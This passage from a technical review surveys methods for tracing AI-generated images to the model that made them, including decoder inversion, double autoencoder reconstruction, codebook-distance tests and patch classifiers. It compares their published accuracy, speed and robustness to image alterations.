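An accused developer can reasonably argue that a match may come from a retrained copy of the network. But finding no match doesn't clear the developer, because the search may have failed or someone may have altered the image.

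Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that developers keep a record of every image they generate. The developer would sign each entry, which would contain the time, the random input, and hashes of the network and the image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file changes. Other computers would check an entry by running the network on the recorded input and comparing the hashes, then add it to a shared public ledger. A developer accused of making an image could point out that the ledger does not contain it.

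The proposal has practical problems, some of which Zhang and colleagues list. Checking an entry requires generating the image again, and it is unclear whether current ledger software could run such a large network or fetch it from outside. A hash matches only exact copies, so a compressed version of a recorded image would appear to be missing from the ledger. The ledger also contains only what the developer records, so for published networks such as BigGAN and StyleGAN2, it would not include images that other people generate on their own computers.

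## Does the same test work for diffusion and autoregressive image generators?

A poor fit in BigGAN and StyleGAN2 doesn't show whether Stable Diffusion, FLUX or another model made an image. An analyst who suspects one of those models has to invert it, which is possible when the developers have published the weights. However, the search works differently, and the results vary much more from model to model.

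### Inverting only the decoder

Stable Diffusion and FLUX are latent diffusion models, which generate an image in two stages:

x = D(C(p, n))

Here p is the text prompt and n is random noise. The diffusion process C turns them into a compressed code, and the decoder D turns the code into pixels. Developers train D together with an encoder E, which compresses images into codes. The two form an autoencoder, trained so that D(E(x)) is as close as possible to the image x.

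To invert the whole model, an analyst would have to find the prompt and the noise, and know which sampler (the procedure for removing the noise) and settings the user chose. *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* avoids this problem by inverting only the decoder, D. Every image the model outputs has an exact code, because the decoder is deterministic and produces the final image.

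The disadvantage, as with W+ and the search after BigGAN's first dense layer, is that D's range is larger than the full model's, because D can also decode codes that the diffusion process would never produce.

The paper's method, LatentTracer, has three steps:

1. The encoder converts the examined image into a starting code, a = E(x).
2. A gradient search adjusts a for 100 steps to bring D(a) closer to x.
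3. The image counts as a match if the remaining error is below a threshold, which comes from 100 of the model's own images and the Grubbs formula discussed earlier.

The starting point of the search makes a large difference. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, random starting codes were on average 1.930 from the true code, and the encoder's were 0.019 away. A search took about 400 steps and 88 seconds per image from a random start, but 100 steps and 22 seconds from the encoder's code. The encoder's code is still not accurate enough to use without the search. When the researchers tried to separate 500 images by Stable Diffusion 2-base from 500 by version 1.5, the two groups' errors overlapped when they used the encoder alone or searched from a random start, but hardly at all when they searched from the encoder's code.

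Across 17 pairs of models, with 500 images from each model, LatentTracer's accuracy averaged 93.4%. The 2023 method of Wang, Chen and colleagues, which starts from random codes, was right about half the time. LatentTracer missed 4% of the inspected model's images and falsely matched 9% of the other models' images. The number of false matches varied between pairs. When version 2-base was the inspected model, none of the 500 images from version 1.5 matched, but when version 1.5 was inspected, 55 of the 500 images from version 2-base did. When the comparison images were photographs, accuracy averaged 97.9% over four models, with 25 false matches in 2,000.

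In another experiment, they passed 1,000 photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. LatentTracer distinguished the results from the original photographs with 98.2% accuracy. No diffusion process was involved, so the test recognises anything that comes out of the decoder, including a photograph that someone has only compressed and restored.

### Large codes and shared decoders

The code of a latent diffusion model is much larger than a GAN's. It is a small grid with several numbers at each position. If the encoder shrinks the width and height by a factor of p and stores C numbers per position, an image of H × W pixels has a code of

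(H/p) × (W/p) × C numbers

The image has 3 × H × W values, or 3p²/C for every number in the code. With the common choices p = 8 and C = 4, this ratio is 48. With C = 16, it is 12. For a 1,024-pixel StyleGAN2 face, the ratio is 6,144 in W and about 341 in W+. A decoder's range therefore has far more dimensions relative to the image than StyleGAN2's, and other images are likely to be closer to it.

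Training has a similar effect. Developers train an autoencoder to reproduce particular photographs, which a GAN's generator never has to do. The test depends on the detail that photographs still lose when a decoder reconstructs them, and this loss shrinks as autoencoders improve.

A second problem is that many models use the same decoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 do, so for an image from either model, even a perfect search would find a code with zero error in both. The LatentTracer experiments left out such pairs.

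This affects many models, because people often retrain only the diffusion part and keep the autoencoder. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) write in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* that model-sharing websites host hundreds of thousands of model versions. In one of their test collections, about ten of 25 generators share the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL. Inverting the whole generator could in most cases distinguish StyleGAN2 from copies with a little extra training, but inverting a decoder cannot distinguish between the models that share it.

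### Reconstructing the image twice

*AEDR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a single reconstruction error no longer works as a test for several newer models. After a gradient search, the errors were around 10⁻⁴ for Stable Diffusion 2-base and around 10⁻⁵ for FLUX. FLUX's errors were of this size both for its own images and for others, and the two groups overlapped heavily. When the groups are this close, differences in image complexity can easily reverse their order.

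Their method, also called AEDR, passes the image through the autoencoder twice, without any search:

x* = D(E(x)), with L₁ = MSE(x*, x)

x** = D(E(x*)), with L₂ = MSE(x**, x*)

It then divides the first loss by the second. An image from the model is already an output of the decoder, so both losses are small and about equal, and the ratio is close to 1. A photograph starts outside the decoder's range. The first pass moves it into that range and removes detail, so the second pass removes less and the ratio is well above 1.

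Suppose a detailed generated image has losses of 0.0008 and 0.0007, and a plain photograph has 0.0003 and 0.0001. The photograph has the smaller first loss, so a single threshold on that loss would misclassify at least one of them. The ratios of first to second loss are about 1.1 and 3, so the generated image correctly gets the lower ratio. Taking the ratio resembles the calibration with a reference model described earlier, except that the image's own reconstruction is the reference.

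The ratio still varies somewhat with texture, so AEDR multiplies it by a measure of homogeneity, which is higher when neighbouring pixels have similar grey levels. To set the threshold, Wang, Yang and colleagues estimated the distribution of the resulting score from 500 of the model's own images. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a tuning set.

Across eight models, LatentTracer recognised 475 to 480 of the 500 images each model had generated, and AEDR recognised 469 to 500. The table shows how many of 500 photographs each method falsely matched, and how long each method took per image.

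| Inspected model | False matches, LatentTracer | False matches, AEDR | Time, LatentTracer | Time, AEDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 83 | 6 | 29.9 s | 0.27 s |
| Stable Diffusion 2-base | 29 | 2 | 32.9 s | 0.25 s |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 417 | 1 | 92.1 s | 0.62 s |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 418 | 3 | 162.9 s | 1.25 s |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 499 | 15 | 29.9 s | 0.69 s |
| FLUX.1-dev | 477 | 25 | 30.6 s | 0.68 s |
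| VQ-Diffusion | 476 | 44 | 12.6 s | 0.06 s |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 83 | 72 | 48.1 s | 0.39 s |

LatentTracer identified 478 of 500 FLUX images as generated by FLUX, but it also identified 477 of 500 photographs that way, so its results could not be used to tell the two apart. It sets its threshold using only the model's own images, which limits how many of those it misses but not how many other images it wrongly accepts.

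AEDR's average accuracy was 96.9% at distinguishing a model's images from photographs and 95.1% at distinguishing them from other models' images, compared with 66.7% and 70.4% for LatentTracer. It was also about 100 times faster. AEDR was weakest on Kandinsky 2.1, where its accuracy over all comparisons was 82.9%, compared with 93.1% for LatentTracer. Kandinsky's autoencoder rounds each part of the code to the nearest entry in a fixed list, and Wang, Yang and colleagues think the rounding disturbs the ratio.

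Better autoencoders may not fully explain LatentTracer's failures. Livne and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion 2-base and 2.1 as nearly identical, yet LatentTracer falsely matched 29 photographs with one and 417 with the other. The search settings or the image size may also matter.

### Detecting diffusion images in general

Some related methods test only whether an image is real or generated. *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, by Wang, Bao and colleagues, introduced an early example, DIRE, in 2023. DIRE uses a diffusion model to convert the image step by step into noise, then to regenerate the image from that noise. The absolute difference between the image and its reconstruction forms a new picture, which tends to be brighter for photographs. An ordinary classifier learns to separate real from generated images using these difference pictures.

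DIRE relies on the reconstructing model copying images from other diffusion models better than it copies photographs. This assumption is looser than the one behind attribution, which is that only one generator has an exact code for an image. It did not hold up well in later tests. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *EIRES* that DIRE averaged 67.2% accuracy on GenImage, a collection of photographs and images from eight generators.

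Jiang, Yan and colleagues argue that a single reconstruction error leaves too narrow a margin between real and generated images, so they propose editing the image and measuring how the error changes. An editing program adds an object, erases one or redraws the whole scene. The error tended to fall for photographs and rise for generated images. Using the largest change over the three edits, they reached an average accuracy of 87.6%. The paper's formula and its pseudocode give opposite decision rules. The pseudocode, which labels an image real if the change is below the threshold, fits the reported results.

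Their comparison also includes AEROBLADE, which measures how well an autoencoder such as Stable Diffusion's reconstructs an image. It correctly classified 96.2% of images when the generated ones came from BigGAN. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reconstructed BigGAN's images more closely than photographs, although Stable Diffusion had made neither. This is good for detection but would be misleading in a test of which model made an image. One possible reason for the difference is that the experiment resized all images to 512 pixels, and enlarging a small image makes it smooth and easy to reconstruct.

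### Autoregressive models and their codebooks

Autoregressive image generators work more like language models. A network predicts a sequence of tokens, each the number of an entry in a fixed codebook. The program looks up the entries, arranges them in a grid of features, and passes the grid to a decoder. Because the numbers of entries and grid positions are finite, the model can output an enormous but finite number of images.

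Zhao, Kerner and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation*, use the codebook to test where an image came from. If the model made the image, then a perfect inverse of the decoder would recover features that exactly match codebook entries. The features of any other image would generally lie between entries. The test therefore measures the distance from the recovered features f to the nearest entries:

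QuantLoss = ‖f − Q(f)‖

where Q replaces each feature vector with the closest one in the codebook. Unlike the other errors in this section, this one compares codes instead of pictures.

The model's own encoder is usually a poor inverse of the decoder, because its developers trained it on photographs. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained it further on images from the generator, for which they knew the correct features. Without this step, the method could distinguish only 6.2% of the images generated by a model called RAR from ImageNet photographs, compared with 100% after it.

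They also used a second signal, which they got by reconstructing each image twice and comparing the losses, as AEDR does. For each of six models (five autoregressive ones and VQ-Diffusion), they tried to separate 1,000 of the model's own images from 1,000 images from each of eight other sources. The figures below give the share of each model's images they identified when the other source was ImageNet photographs and the threshold allowed 1% false matches.

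| Model | LatentTracer | AEDR | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | 93.5% | 50.9% | 100% |
| RAR | 6.0% | 29.5% | 100% |
| Taming | 73.0% | 80.4% | 100% |
| VAR | 3.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Infinity | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.4% |
| VQ-Diffusion | 97.7% | 89.7% | 100% |

In 47 of the 48 comparisons, the new method found at least 99.1% of the generated images. In the other, the method found 85.6% of Infinity's images when they were compared with photographs from LAION, a collection of pictures from the web.

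These results are a best case in two ways. First, Zhao and colleagues report the best combination of signals for each model, and the choice can matter a lot. For Infinity against ImageNet, the codebook distance alone identified 99.4% of Infinity's images, but multiplying it by the second signal reduced this to 0.0%. Second, the 1% limit on false matches applies to each comparison separately, so an analyst who has to fix one threshold in advance may do worse. Even at a 1% rate, false matches can outnumber correct ones when few of the examined images came from the model.

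VAR needs extra work because it builds an image by adding together several grids of tokens, from coarse to fine. Choosing the nearest entry one grid at a time does not recover the original tokens, and the codebook distance found only 0.4% of VAR's images. A gradient search over all the grids together raised this to 95.0%, but took about eight seconds per image, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for most of the other models.

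The codebook signal can still be detected after some processing. Testing for it identified 91.7% of RAR's images after JPEG compression at quality 60, and 96.1% when the encoder's extra training had included altered images. LatentTracer identified 4.8% and AEDR 8.9%.

### Clean and altered images in a 2026 benchmark

The team behind AEDR later published a broader comparison. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, tested seven latent diffusion models. For each one, they mixed 500 of its images with 500 from each of the other six and 500 photographs. This table gives the AUC for unaltered images:

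| Inspected model | LatentTracer | AEDR |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1-base | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.770 | 0.996 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.765 | 0.999 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.679 | 0.993 |
| FLUX.2 | 0.615 | 0.998 |
| PixArt | 0.544 | 0.998 |

The released LatentTracer program supports only the first two of these models, and Wang, Yang and colleagues adapted it for the other five. LatentTracer does very well on the two and poorly on the five, so the adaptation may explain part of the drop. A badly chosen threshold can't be the cause, because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

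AEDR is excellent on unaltered images but sensitive to small changes in geometry. Its average AUC fell to 0.602 after shrinking the images to seven-eighths of their width and height, to 0.647 after rotating them by two degrees, and to 0.603 after flipping them, even though a flip changes no pixel values. Greatly reducing the colour saturation is much easier to see, but the average AUC was still 0.992.

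The new method in the paper, SpCon, also reconstructs each image twice. Instead of dividing one total loss by the other, it splits each change into 16 frequency bands for each of the three colours and computes

z = log(energy of the first change) − log(energy of the second change)

in every band. This gives 48 numbers per image. If an alteration multiplies both energies in a band by the same factor, z stays the same, while a ratio of totals usually shifts. SpCon then checks whether the 48 numbers look more like those of the model's own images or those of reference images from elsewhere.

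Wang, Yang and colleagues set one threshold per method and model, aiming for 1% false matches, and used it in every test to see how the methods would do in practice. "Altered" covers 34 kinds and strengths of processing, and "shared" means the images had passed through Telegram, WeChat or Facebook.

| Method | Found, unaltered | Found, altered | Found, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentTracer | 27.3% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
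| AEDR | 75.4% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| SpCon, only the model's own references | 70.3% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| SpCon, with unrelated references | 95.8% | 45.7% | 39.5% |
| SpCon, with references from the competing sources | 99.8% | 69.0% | 66.1% |

The actual rate of false matches stayed below 1.2% in every case. SpCon did worse than AEDR when its only references were the model's own images, so its advantage here depends on having examples from other sources. The best version needs examples from the same sources it has to reject, which an analyst may not have.

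Even that version is less reliable on images altered several times. Its AUC fell from 0.984 after one alteration to 0.863 after two and 0.643 after three. Wang, Yang and colleagues also confirm that none of these methods can reliably distinguish between models with the same or very similar autoencoders.

### Classifiers that need only sample images

Livne and colleagues identify an image's generator without reconstructing the image. Their program cuts the image into patches of 64 × 64 pixels, and a small network scores each patch for every candidate generator. The program then picks the generator with the highest average score. Training requires 750 images per generator but no access to any model's weights, so the method also works for commercial services that keep their weights secret.

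On the collection of 25 generators mentioned above, this classifier identified the right generator for 98.9% of images. About ten of those generators share the same autoencoder, so the diffusion process must leave its own traces in the pixels. On another collection, with 27 generators and more varied images, accuracy was 95.0%.

Livne and colleagues also recreated AEDR's eight-model test. Their classifier reached 99.5%, compared with AEDR's published 95.1%, and took about three milliseconds per image. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it was trained on examples from both models in each pair and only had to choose between them, whereas AEDR tests whether an image fits one model.

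Like inversion, the classifier has difficulty when an image's true source is not among the candidate generators. The researchers trained it on images from 17 generators and tested whether it would reject images from ten others. It did fairly well overall but was weakest on retrained versions of the training generators, whose images it attributed with high confidence to the related generators in the training set.

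A classifier is now faster and more accurate if the analyst can collect enough images from every candidate model. Inversion, however, needs the weights of only one model, and it produces a reconstruction that a person can compare with the examined image. This comparison is informative with StyleGAN2, because its reconstruction of a photograph has visible errors. The errors are much harder to see with recent diffusion models. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 10⁻⁵ means a typical value is off by about 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A photograph and its FLUX reconstruction would look the same, and an analyst would have to amplify the differences to see them.
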